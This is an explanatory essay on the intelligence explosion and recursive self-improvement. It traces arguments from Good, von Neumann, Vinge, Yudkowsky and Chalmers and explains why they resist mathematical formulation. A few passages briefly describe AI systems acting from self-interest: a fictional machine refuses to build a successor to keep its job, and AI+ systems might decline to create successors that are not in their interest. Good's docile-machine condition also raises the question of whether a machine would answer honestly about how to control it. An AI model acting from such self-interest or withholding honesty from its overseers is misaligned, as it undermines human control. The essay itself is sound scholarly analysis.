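# The intelligence explosion and recursive self-improvement in philosophy, and why they have resisted mathematical formulation

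## What is an intelligence explosion supposed to be?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence to far above the human level, in which each generation of machines designs a more capable one. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Philosophers, computer scientists and economists have debated it since, mostly in words. Several have tried to turn it into equations or theorems, but none of these attempts has become standard.

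Part of the trouble is that writers often use "recursive self-improvement", "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" interchangeably. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) call recursive self-improvement the mechanism, an intelligence explosion the process it would drive, and a singularity the end state. This is a decent first approximation, although "singularity" has at least three meanings and only one of them is anything like an end state.

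### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which a system improves itself or builds a successor, and the improvement includes the ability to make further improvements. A chess program that gets stronger by playing thousands of games against itself has improved itself, but the improvement is not recursive unless the program also gets better at improving chess programs.

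In *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), Peter Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses chess to distinguish three tasks. The first is playing a game. The second is building an endgame table (a stored list of results for positions with few pieces left), and playing games is not an efficient way to do it. The third is improving the program that generates such tables, and success at this makes the engine itself easier to improve. An engine could get stronger at playing for years without any progress on the third task.

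The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describes a recursively self-improving system as one that "gets better at getting better". His 2015 paper, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes this from two weaker processes, self-modification and ordinary self-improvement. In self-modification, a program's code changes without becoming better, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to escape detection. In ordinary self-improvement, a program tunes its own performance but keeps its basic method. A recursively self-improving program could replace its method altogether, more than once, with each version better than the original at producing the next. Yampolskiy also excludes hardware upgrades such as more memory or a faster processor, which help almost any system but do not make it better at improving itself. For that, the system would have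 to engineer a new kind of memory.

One of his examples shows how a program can improve itself and soon stop improving. A program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster is applied to its own source code. The first pass might bring a gain of 20 percent and the second 3 percent (the figures are illustrative). After a few more passes the gains stop, because the faster version uses the same optimization techniques as the slower one.

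Definitions of RSI differ on whether the rewriting program counts. Yampolskiy writes that a true RSI system is theorised to escape diminishing returns and make more substantial improvements over time, and by that definition the program never qualified. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, deliberately uses the term more broadly, including cases where people still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains quickly fade. Ord's usage is better for assessing the argument, because it lets us use the term for the loop and ask separately how fast the loop makes anything grow. If RSI had to escape diminishing returns, it would lead to ever larger improvements by definition, and the whole dispute would shift to whether any such system could exist.

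The word "self" can also mislead. A footnote in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it as purely structural, meaning only that the process acts on itself, with no further philosophical meaning. One program does not have to rewrite its own code, and Good's machines designed other machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that the loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing infrastructure together, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

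*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) tests whether a loop is recursive by checking whether a change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement comes about. For robots and other physical systems, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) splits this into three questions: whether the system acts better, whether the new training procedure teaches better, and whether the improved improver improves itself. For a robot that now picks up cups more reliably, the answer to the first question is yes, but the answers to the other two may be no.

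Sunehag's criterion is stricter. The older system must have helped to produce its successor, and the successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. This has to continue over several generations to count as recursive improvement. He measures each improvement against the system that made it, because reaching a fixed score can become easier even when making further improvements of the same size does not. If work comes in whole steps and the first improvement takes 1,000 of them, the work needed for an improvement of that size can fall at most 999 times in a row. For a longer chain, either the size of the improvement or the amount of outside information the systems may use has to change.

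Most research labeled "self-improving" is more modest than any of this. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that the field uses its terms loosely and inconsistently. They classify nearly all the papers as work on "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed external standard, such as a test suite or a proof checker. They reserve "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that also change the standard or the process by which they improve.

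### Intelligence, speed and the word "singularity"

The philosopher David Chalmers brought the subject into an academic philosophy journal with *The Singularity* (2010). In a later reply to 26 commentaries on that article, he defined an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase to far more than human intelligence, as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones. The definition requires both the rapid increase and the succession of generations. Recursive self-improvement that peters out is therefore not an explosion. Nor is a single human breakthrough that produces a vastly superior machine in one jump, since it involves no generations of machines.

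A speed explosion is the same loop applied to computing speed alone. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out the argument in 1985. Suppose that computer speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that human-level machines take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now run twice as fast, so their next two years of work fit into one calendar year, the two after that into six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years, even though the designers never become more intelligent.

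Chalmers calls the intelligence explosion and the speed explosion logically independent, meaning that either could happen without the other. For example, machines might grow more intelligent with each generation while every generation took as long as the last. In his combined case, if a machine could build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent in two years of its own working time, and if this could go on indefinitely, then both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four calendar years. He acknowledges that this is physically impossible, but claims that both might still get close to the physical limits.

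Chalmers assumes that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence. This assumption matters for the mathematics because speed has an obvious unit, operations per second, and intelligence does not. Gains in efficiency similarly stand in for gains in intelligence in many recent economic models, in which AI systems become cheaper to run and so supply more labour of the same quality. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" and observes that no one has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion.

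The term "singularity" covers all of this and more. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced it in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil spread it with a popular book in 2005. Chalmers distinguishes three senses. In the loose sense, it means ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the moderate sense, which he adopts, it means an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not speed also explodes or anything tends toward infinity. In the strict sense, it means a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. The most common position is probably to accept the moderate claim and think the strict one absurd. Ord is not sure that anyone working on such models expects a real quantity to reach infinity in finite time.

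### Three kinds of growth

The word "explosion" could describe at least three kinds of growth curve, which differ in how their percentage growth rate changes over time.

Exponential growth adds the same percentage in each equal period of time. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate rises without limit, so the quantity eventually overtakes any exponential. Singular growth passes every finite level before a particular date, so its graph climbs towards a vertical line at that date.

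| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 |
| Super-exponential | 100 | 110 | 132 | 172 | 240 |
| Singular | 100 | 133 | 200 | 400 | no value |

The exponential row grows by 10 percent a year. The super-exponential row grows by 10 percent in the first year, then 20, 30 and 40 percent. The singular row follows a smooth curve through Solomonoff's doublings, the first of which takes two years, the second one year and the third six months. It reaches 800 after three and a half years and 1,600 three months later, and it passes every finite number before the end of the fourth year.

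A super-exponential curve of the kind in the table keeps speeding up, as singular growth does, but its value is finite on every date. Ord uses a similar series of rates, 10, 20 and 30 percent a month, to warn against inferring a coming singularity from rising growth rates. Whether an improvement loop could produce singular growth depends largely on how short each cycle can become.

Good's argument does not choose between the rows. Each machine builds a better one, and that is true along all three.

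### Ranks and amounts

Every row in the table also depends on 200 being twice as much as 100. That is true of money and computing speed, but it may not be true of intelligence, which might be measurable only on an ordinal scale, not a cardinal one.

The finishing order of a footrace is an ordinal measure. It shows that Anna beat Ben and Ben beat Carla, but not by how much. The finishing times are a cardinal measure, in which the size of the gaps also has meaning. An ordinal measure of intelligence is enough to state that each machine is more intelligent than its maker, but not that the rise is rapid, that one system is 10 percent more intelligent than another, or that growth is exponential. Even the claim that a machine is far more intelligent than humans requires more than a ranking. Chalmers suggests that a superintelligent system should be at least as far above the most intelligent human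 as that human is above a mouse, which compares the sizes of two gaps.

Even when something can be measured, the shape of its growth can depend on the scale. The intensity of a sound can be given in watts per square metre or in decibels, where every tenfold increase in intensity adds ten. A noise that becomes ten times as intense each minute grows exponentially in watts per square metre, but by a steady ten decibels a minute. Engineers can convert between the two scales and know what each is useful for. With AI capability, Ord notes, there is often little agreement about which scale is the natural one, or even about whether there is a fact of the matter.

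### What a formulation would have to supply

A mathematical version of the idea requires a set of systems, a way to compare them, a rule for what each system can produce, and a measure of time.

For a narrow subject such as chess, this is not hard. The systems could be all chess programs below a certain length that can also write programs, compared by their results in a fixed tournament. For each one, we could record the strongest program it can write with a given amount of computing, and how many hours the writing takes. Whether the result is an explosion or a fizzle would then have a definite answer. For intelligence, it is contentious which systems to include, how to compare them, what each one can build, and how long that takes.

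Defining the set of systems requires deciding what counts as part of each system. A language model usually runs inside a larger program that sends it prompts and checks its answers. Sunehag remarks that what such a system can do may depend on whether the surrounding program counts as part of it. If human researchers are also involved, it may depend on whether they count too.

Comparing generations requires a standard because, as Chen and colleagues insist, "better" always means better by some evaluator. Sunehag requires the same evaluator for every generation, but open-ended RSI, in Chen's sense, has no fixed outside standard. Open-ended RSI can meet Sunehag's requirement only if an outside observer keeps applying the old test to systems that no longer optimize for it, and it is then unclear how much a change in score would mean.

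Whether Good's reasoning holds depends on the production rule, which must give the best successor that a system at each level of ability can build. It is quite possible for a more able designer to build a successor only slightly better than itself. The clock matters because a line of machines, each cleverer than the last but built a century apart, would satisfy all the conditions so far without alarming anyone.

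Each attempt since 1965 supplies some of the four elements. Chalmers has systems, numbers attached to them and a function for what each can create, but he specifies time only as "soon after", which he defines as within decades. Solomonoff included time and had a natural unit, but only for speed. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) gained exactness by formally defining just one class of RSI systems. It simulated a restricted version, in which the running time grew only with the logarithm of the number of candidates to search. Sunehag has a standard of comparison and a test for what a system can produce, but his criterion counts work rather than calendar time. He allows that progress can speed up in calendar time while each comparable improvement takes more work than the last. Ord treats time in more detail than any of them, but finds it "remarkably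 unclear" what the growing quantity in his equations should represent.

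## Who first argued for it, and what exactly did they argue?

Good (1965) makes his whole argument in three sentences near the start of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 58-page book chapter mostly about how brains store meaning. He based the chapter on talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. The idea was older, since he cites three of his own earlier pieces to support it, including a book review from 1951.

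### The argument in steps

Split up and lightly reworded, the three sentences come to this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
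5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

The word "unquestionably" appears in step 4, which has the least support of the five. Step 1 is a definition, and few people would dispute step 2. Together they imply that the machine is far better than any person at designing machines. Step 3 is a stronger claim, because "even better" has to mean better than the machine itself.

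Chalmers fills the gap by arguing that if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. Because it is a better designer than people, it can design something better than their best, and therefore better than itself. This is valid if a better designer is one that can reach better designs. But a machine might also surpass human engineers by finishing in an afternoon what would take them ten years, without producing a design they could not have reached eventually. It would be a much better designer in one ordinary sense, but might still be unable to design a machine better than itself.

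Another question is whether the machine must outperform a team or only an individual. Good's definition compares it with "any man", but large teams build complicated machines, with the help of computers. Good himself expected people and machines in very close partnership to perform the best intellectual feats until an ultraintelligent machine arrived. Such a team could build a machine that is a better designer than each of its members but not better than the team. Good does not discuss this case, though perhaps the word "far" in his definition covers it, or perhaps many copies of the machine could form a team of their own.

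Step 4 requires step 3 to repeat. People designed the first machine, so it only had to be a better designer than people. The second machine has to be a better designer than the first, the third a better designer than the second, and so on, but the definition guarantees only that each is a better designer than people. Chalmers says only that the repetition follows "by similar reasoning", and the reasoning is similar if greater intelligence brings greater design ability at every level.

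Machines could keep designing better machines forever without producing an explosion. Suppose we could score them, and the first scored 100 and its successors 110, 115 and 117.5, with each gain half the one before. No machine would ever reach 120. Good makes no claim about the size of the gains or how long each generation takes.

Good considers whether a machine that could design a better one would do so. In a science fiction story he had read, a machine refuses because it does not want to lose its job. Good replies that the machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment. Under Yampolskiy's definition, this would count as recursive self-improvement only if the machine also designed the equipment.

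Good's paragraph is simple, but it does not prove step 3, although an article on Gizmodo calls it a "simple and elegant proof". Fifty years later, Yampolskiy still described whether a system of any capability can intentionally invent a more capable one as the fundamental open problem of the field.

### The docile machine

Chalmers and Yampolskiy both quote the three sentences, but end the last one just before "provided that the machine is docile enough". Good also drops the condition when he restates the claim in his conclusions. The condition is odd because people would learn how to control the machine by asking it, so it would already have to be obedient enough to answer honestly.

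Good saw both promise and danger in an ultraintelligent machine. He opens the chapter by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. Two pages later, he estimates its value. Someone had put the economist J. M. Keynes's value to the world at 100,000 million pounds or more, and Good suggests that the machine would be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much. But he adds that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make humanity redundant.

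### What the rest of the chapter is about

Besides the three sentences, Good's discussion of the explosion consists of the reply about the reluctant machine, an answer to one other objection, and a couple of sentences in the conclusions. The other objection came from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that nobody needs a machine with human intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build it could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. This is the closest he comes to a rule relating the resources put into a machine to its intelligence, and he does not say where the factor of two comes from.

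Most of the chapter is about memory and meaning. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a huge artificial neural network and to be fluent in ordinary language, so he wanted to know how a network of neurons could hold the meaning of a sentence. He started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that an idea corresponds to a "cell assembly", a group of neurons that fire together. Good added smaller groups, or subassemblies, which several assemblies can share and which stay active for a while after an assembly has stopped firing. In his account, hearing a statement leaves some subassemblies active, and these make certain thoughts more likely to come next. The statement's meaning for the person who hears it lies in these tendencies.

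He even gives a formula, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities. The first is the probability that a particular assembly fires next if someone has told you that the statement is true, and the second is the probability if they have told you that it is false. If you are eight times as likely to think of a taxi after hearing that the train is late as after hearing that it is not, the value for the taxi assembly is the logarithm of 8, or 3 in base two. The values for all assemblies, in all circumstances, represent what "the train is late" means to you.

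Good also explains why a brain would store meanings rather than just wordings. If every proposition can be worded in a hundred ways, a brain that stored only wordings would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 links for each pair of associated propositions, while a brain that stored meanings would need one.

Good, who named the intelligence explosion, was willing to write equations about subjects that were speculative and hard to define. His chapter has formulas for recall and for meaning, and an appendix on interactions between events, but no formula for the explosion. He had the mathematical skill to attempt one, and probably thought the step was too obvious to need it, which would fit with his word "unquestionably".

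He did not derive his forecast either. He considered it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The closest he came to a timetable was to expect that, by about 1980, close cooperation between people and machines would produce feats that would attract large grants. He also guessed that most of the struggle would lie in reaching the intelligence of an ape, because a baby's first acquaintance with the world seemed to him more remarkable than anything it learns later. If so, relatively little work would remain to reach human intelligence, but the guess rests on his opinion about babies, and he did not connect it with the explosion.

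### Before Good

Good found it curious how seldom anyone made his point outside science fiction. Within science fiction, Chalmers names a pulp magazine story, *The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932), as perhaps the most notable forerunner. In the story, aliens attack Earth in the year 2538. Machines respond by combining the knowledge of many existing science machines in a new one, F-1, which they finish in a day. F-1 builds a smaller machine, F-2, and wrecks itself in the process. F-2 decides that F-1 is not worth repairing because "my type is better". After the aliens have killed all but two of the remaining humans, F-2 creates a being of pure force, which sends the aliens home.

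"The Last Evolution" describes a succession of ever better machines, appearing within days of each other, 33 years before Good, but it gives no argument that this would happen. Unlike in Good's version, a human scientist supplies the intuitive leap behind both F-2 and the being of force, so the machines do not produce their successors alone. The succession also ends, with the beings of force as the "last evolution" of the title.

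The mathematician John von Neumann came closer to a theory. In the late 1940s he asked how a machine could build another at least as complex as itself, when the machines of his day could make only things simpler than themselves. He concluded that machines below a critical size produce simpler ones, but that above this size the process can become "explosive", with each machine producing others that are more complex and have "higher potentialities" than itself. An editor published these remarks in 1966, after von Neumann's death.

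The part of this about copying has a mathematical basis. Von Neumann worked out that a self-reproducing machine needs two parts, the machine itself and a tape with its description. Zhang and colleagues point out that the existence of such machines follows from the logician Stephen Kleene's theorem about programs that refer to their own text. But von Neumann had no theorem for the explosive case, and he never defined the "complication" that was supposed to increase, beyond calling it "the potentiality to do things".

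Zhang and colleagues suggest that the critical size could now be expressed as the length of the shortest description of a self-reproducing automaton. I doubt von Neumann would have accepted this, because he was explicitly concerned with how involved an object's purposive operations are, not how involved the object itself is. A long list of random instructions, for example, has no short description but is useless.

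Von Neumann's name is more often attached to a different remark. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary for the American Mathematical Society, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Ulam, a mathematician and longtime friend of von Neumann's, paraphrases the conversation without making clear which of them chose the phrase. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, but Ulam doesn't name a function or mention machines that design machines. The remark anticipates the later use of the word "singularity" but contributes nothing to Good's argument.

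### From Minsky to the three schools

A year after Good's chapter appeared, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made a similar prediction, which Yampolskiy quotes. Minsky expected programs to evolve fast once they had "a genuine capacity for self-improvement", refining both their own workings and their model of those workings. The model is a new element, and a sensible one, since a program that misunderstands its own workings will probably make poor changes to them. Minsky also wrote of a threshold but found it hard to say how close it was. The prediction depends on what makes the capacity "genuine", which he does not explain in the passage.

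In 1983, Vinge mainly contributed the name "singularity" and a claim about prediction. In his column in the magazine *Omni*, quoted in the SF Dictionary, he compares the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole and expects the world to "pass far beyond our understanding". It bothered him that this would make realistic science fiction about an interstellar future impossible. His claim does not require a loop of self-improvement, because a single mind that we cannot predict would be enough. Good had made the same point in passing when he declined to guess what principles later machines would use.

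Ten years later, Vinge (1993) made the loop explicit in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. He predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added to Good's argument that more intelligent entities would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". He also allowed that the process could start without a machine built to be intelligent, through large computer networks that "wake up", people linked very closely to computers, or biological improvements to the human brain.

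Vinge supports the shorter time scale with an analogy. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, while people can adapt faster by trying things out in their heads. A greater intelligence might bring a similar speedup. Vinge also writes that "there seems no reason why" a succession of ever more intelligent entities would not follow. This shifts the burden of proof to doubters, but there is an obvious reason for doubt, since each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

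Vinge derives the thirty-year forecast separately, largely from the steady improvement of computer hardware. We might use such a trend to predict when the first superhuman machine will arrive, but not what that machine could build. The same is true of Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers reports that this prediction depends on when we will be able to emulate an entire human brain, and that most neuroscientists seem to find the estimates overoptimistic. The roboticist Hans Moravec, like Solomonoff before him, made calculations about computing speed, but these don't show how intelligence would grow.

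The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky also based his first argument on hardware. In 1996 he predicted a singularity by 2021, but he later marked the article "obsolete" and stopped endorsing the argument. His more lasting contribution, in 2001, was the idea of a "seed AI", a system built from the start to improve itself. As long as it can improve its own design, a seed AI could start at a much lower level than the machine in Good's argument, which is already far above every human. Yampolskiy mentions the objection that this is a "Catch 22", because starting the process might itself require more than human ability.

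According to Zhang and colleagues, Yudkowsky's definition of recursive self-improvement requires that it increase the capacity to improve. This identifies the right kind of process but provides no way to measure that capacity. Yampolskiy lists further terms that Yudkowsky introduced later. A "cascade" is one development leading to another, and a "cycle" is a repeatable cascade that comes back to benefit the original improvement. An "insight" is new information that greatly increases the ability to improve things. These terms are useful for describing an explosion but don't provide a way to predict one.

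In 2007 Yudkowsky divided thinking about the singularity into three schools: Kurzweil's "accelerating change", Vinge's "event horizon", beyond which we cannot predict the future, and Good's "intelligence explosion". The distinction is useful because the three claims need different evidence. Technology could accelerate for centuries with people doing all the designing. One incomprehensible mind would create an event horizon even if it never built another. An intelligence explosion could in principle start slowly and be predictable, if we knew the rule that relates each machine to the next. Vinge drew on all three in his 1993 paper, using hardware trends to estimate the date, Good's loop of machines designing better machines to describe what follows, and the event horizon to explain why nobody can say more.

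Yudkowsky's division sorts the claims but doesn't prove any of them. His 2013 study of the growth rates involved, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, still begins by quoting Good's paragraph, and its last section is titled "An Open Problem".

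## What is the most careful philosophical argument, and which premise carries it?

Chalmers's 2010 article restated Good's argument as a list of premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, calls the article the first detailed and comprehensive philosophical analysis of the idea, but he is hardly a neutral judge, because he edited the journal issue that opened the debate on it. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, also counts the article among the leading philosophical defences, although he thinks that it rests on undersupported assumptions about growth.

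Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is superintelligence by his human-to-mouse standard. The argument then has three premises:

1. Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
2. Extension: if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

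Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", and so is the conclusion that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these loose time frames because many advocates of the idea expected the first step to take only decades. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but thought it more likely than not by 2100.

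### Absent defeaters

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Situational defeaters include wars, accidents and shortages of resources. Motivational defeaters include a decision not to build the next machine or a ban on building it. The reluctance of the machine in Good's science fiction story would be a motivational defeater.

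Such a clause could easily make the argument empty. If a defeater were anything that prevents an intelligence explosion, the conclusion would be that an explosion will happen unless something prevents it. Chalmers avoids this by counting only obstacles to using an ability as defeaters. If machines turn out to be unable to design better machines, the argument fails, because that inability is not a defeater.

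Chalmers admits in a footnote that the line between a defeater and a false premise is blurry. Suppose a machine has worked out how to find a better design, but the search would use more electricity than the world produces. We could say that the machine has the ability but lacks the electricity, which is a defeater and leaves the argument intact, or that it never had the ability, which makes a premise false. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature eventually stop because resources run short. He expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, but gives no calculation.

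Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind. AI+ systems might decline to build successors, because people designed them that way or because they see that successors would not be in their interest. An advocate could answer that a single AI+ with a strong wish to build better machines would be enough. Chalmers agrees if that system comes first, but thinks other AI+ systems might be able to stop a later one. He is also unsure how long governments could keep blocking the research. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy about this, they agreed that the United States would not block it, because doing so would make another country more likely to get there first.

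### From people to AI+

The first two premises only have to establish that there will be a machine somewhat more intelligent than people. For the equivalence premise, Chalmers relies mainly on brain emulation, a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that the emulation would be AI.

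The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus have argued that no computer could emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that the argument for an intelligence explosion does not require a computer. If the brain relies on unusual physical processes, engineers could presumably build an artificial system that uses them too. The philosopher John Searle objects that an emulation might behave intelligently without having a mind. In response, Chalmers defines intelligence by a system's behaviour and its dispositions to behave. He can then set consciousness aside, because a machine that acted superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it felt anything.

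His second argument for equivalence is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers exist only where evolution succeeded in producing intelligence, so our own existence is weak evidence that success is easy. Chalmers had some sympathy with their attempt to rescue the argument, but in his reply he gave the argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation to support the premise.

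The extension premise depends on the idea of an extendible method. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. If AI comes from such a method, AI+ follows more or less by definition. Chalmers points out that human reproduction doesn't obviously qualify, since doing it better wouldn't necessarily produce more intelligent children. Emulation doesn't obviously qualify either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is still a copy of that brain. But people have improved almost every program they have written, and machine learning and artificial evolution seem just as open to improvement. Even if emulation isn't extendible, emulated brains could help to find a method that is.

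The AI researcher Drew McDermott (2012) attacks this premise in *Theorem (informal statement)*, where he claims that no method is extendible in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that computers can quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check, which most computer scientists believe is false. However, McDermott's version of "extendible" requires each new program to solve, in a reasonable time, every problem up to a steadily growing size in a class that nobody knows how to solve quickly. AI+ only has to be better than the best human, and humans cannot solve those problems quickly either.

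*The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes another objection, from the computer scientist Toby Walsh. Walsh thinks the idea of a singularity is based on confusing intelligence at a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at that task. His example is Chalmers's remark that, if we produce AI by machine learning, we will probably be able to improve the learning algorithm soon after. In that remark, though, people improve the algorithm, as they have many times before. Walsh's distinction is important, but it applies to the amplification premise, which requires machines to improve machines.

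### The induction

To support amplification, Chalmers turns Good's "even better machines" into a sequence. AI₁ is the first AI+, and AI₀ is whoever made it, probably people. The difference in intelligence between them is δ, and one system is "significantly" more intelligent than another if the gap is at least δ. AI₂ is a system created by AI₁ that is significantly more intelligent than AI₁, AI₃ is a system created by AI₂ that is significantly more intelligent than AI₂, and so on.

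With made-up scores, the reasoning goes like this:

- AI₀ scores 100 and creates AI₁, which scores 110, so δ is 10.
- Assume that a system significantly more intelligent than its maker can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its maker can create.
- AI₀ was able to create a system scoring 110. AI₁ can therefore create one scoring at least 120, and absent defeaters it does. This is AI₂.
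- AI₂ is at least 10 points above AI₁, so by the same assumption it can create a system at least 10 points above anything AI₁ can create. This is AI₃, with at least 130.

The same step works for AI₄ and for every later machine. This is a valid argument by mathematical induction, which establishes every case from a first case and a rule for getting from each case to the next. It also repairs the weak point in Good's version, because each machine is now a better designer than its maker, not just than people.

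The argument also requires the gains to add up to AI++. If AI++ required a score of 10,000, or 100 times human intelligence, and each machine gained 10 points, the 990th machine would reach it. Chalmers prefers to treat δ as a ratio. If each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who started the sequence. He concedes that the measure of intelligence has to be sensible, because rescaling it can make the argument fail.

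The argument is therefore valid, and the doubtful part is the assumption in the second step. Chalmers calls this assumption the "proportionality thesis" and says it is the most crucial one in the argument.

### The proportionality thesis

According to the proportionality thesis, an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If AI₁ is 10 percent more intelligent than its makers, the best system it can design is at least 10 percent more intelligent than the best they can design.

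Chalmers gives an example of how this might fail. A 10 percent increase in intelligence might lead to only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Starting from 100, the scores would be 110, 115.5, 118.4 and 119.9. The product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … never exceeds about 1.214, so the total gain is only about 21 percent, which is far short of AI++.

Halving is a steep decline, so it is worth checking what happens when the gains shrink more slowly.

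| Each gain as a share of the one before | First gains (percent) | Upper limit, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 10, 5, 2.5 | 1.21 |
| 90 percent | 10, 9, 8.1 | 2.65 |
| 99 percent | 10, 9.9, 9.8 | about 17,000 |
| 100 percent | 10, 10, 10 | none |

If each gain is 99 percent of the one before, the thesis is strictly false but the outcome hardly changes, since the 65th machine passes the hundredfold mark instead of the 49th. If each gain is 90 percent of the one before, the machines never reach three times human intelligence. A general impression that cleverer designers build cleverer machines is much too imprecise to tell us which of these cases is right.

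In his reply to the article, McDermott called the argument unsound because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, will reach a limit. Chalmers correctly answered that his definitions rule out such a series, since every gain in the sequence must be at least δ. In the halving case, AI₁ is 10 percent better than its makers, but the best machine it can build is only 5 percent better again. That machine doesn't qualify as AI₂, so the sequence ends at AI₁. McDermott's series therefore doesn't make the argument invalid, but if real gains shrank that way, the premise that each machine can create the next would be false. Chalmers agrees that this premise is open to question but says that McDermott's formal point gives no reason to question it.

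McDermott also argued that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that he needs an extendible method only for the small step from AI to AI+. After that, he expects the machines to keep finding new methods because they are more intelligent. This expectation again assumes that intelligence improves design at a sufficient rate.

As evidence for the thesis, Chalmers suggests that a 10 percent increase in abilities related to intelligence would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and so to gains of much more than 10 percent in the next generation. He compares Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their design abilities was relatively small, he says, but Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance.

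The comparison is weaker than it looks because it measures the supposedly small gap between two people and the large gap between their products on different scales. The thesis is about how intelligent the product is, and a computer of Turing's time, though enormously useful, was not more intelligent than Turing. The example also involves only human designers, while the thesis has to hold for designers many times more intelligent than any human. The example does show that a modest advantage in ability can decide whether someone makes a discovery at all. That is some reason to expect large gains at first, but it is little evidence about the thirtieth generation.

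Chalmers also considers whether machines might get stuck at a design that no small change improves. He thinks this is less likely because minds can vary in so many ways, and because a designer who sees a better but different kind of system can build it directly, without getting there through small changes. These are reasons to believe that a better design exists and that someone could reach it, not estimates of how much better it would be.

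As Chalmers points out, the thesis needs only one type of system that can always produce a better system of the same type, provided we can build the first AI+ of that type. It might only have to hold for 100 generations, if that many gains of δ amount to superintelligence. This restriction is sensible, since nobody needs to defend a claim about infinitely intelligent machines. But the gains still must not shrink much over many generations, and there is no evidence about any of those generations.

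Chalmers writes that it was a "mild disappointment" that none of the commentators focused on the thesis, because he suspects that the success of his arguments may largely depend on it. Awret reports that the AI researcher Igor Aleksander did raise the possibility of diminishing returns in design capacity. Chalmers answers other points of Aleksander's.

After a talk at Berkeley, Chalmers heard one of the most interesting responses from a teacher in the audience, who remarked that the argument about designing machines might also apply to teaching people. Chalmers turned the remark into a parody of Good's argument. Suppose we could train a superteacher, who surpasses every existing teacher in all teaching activities. Training teachers is one of these activities, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion.

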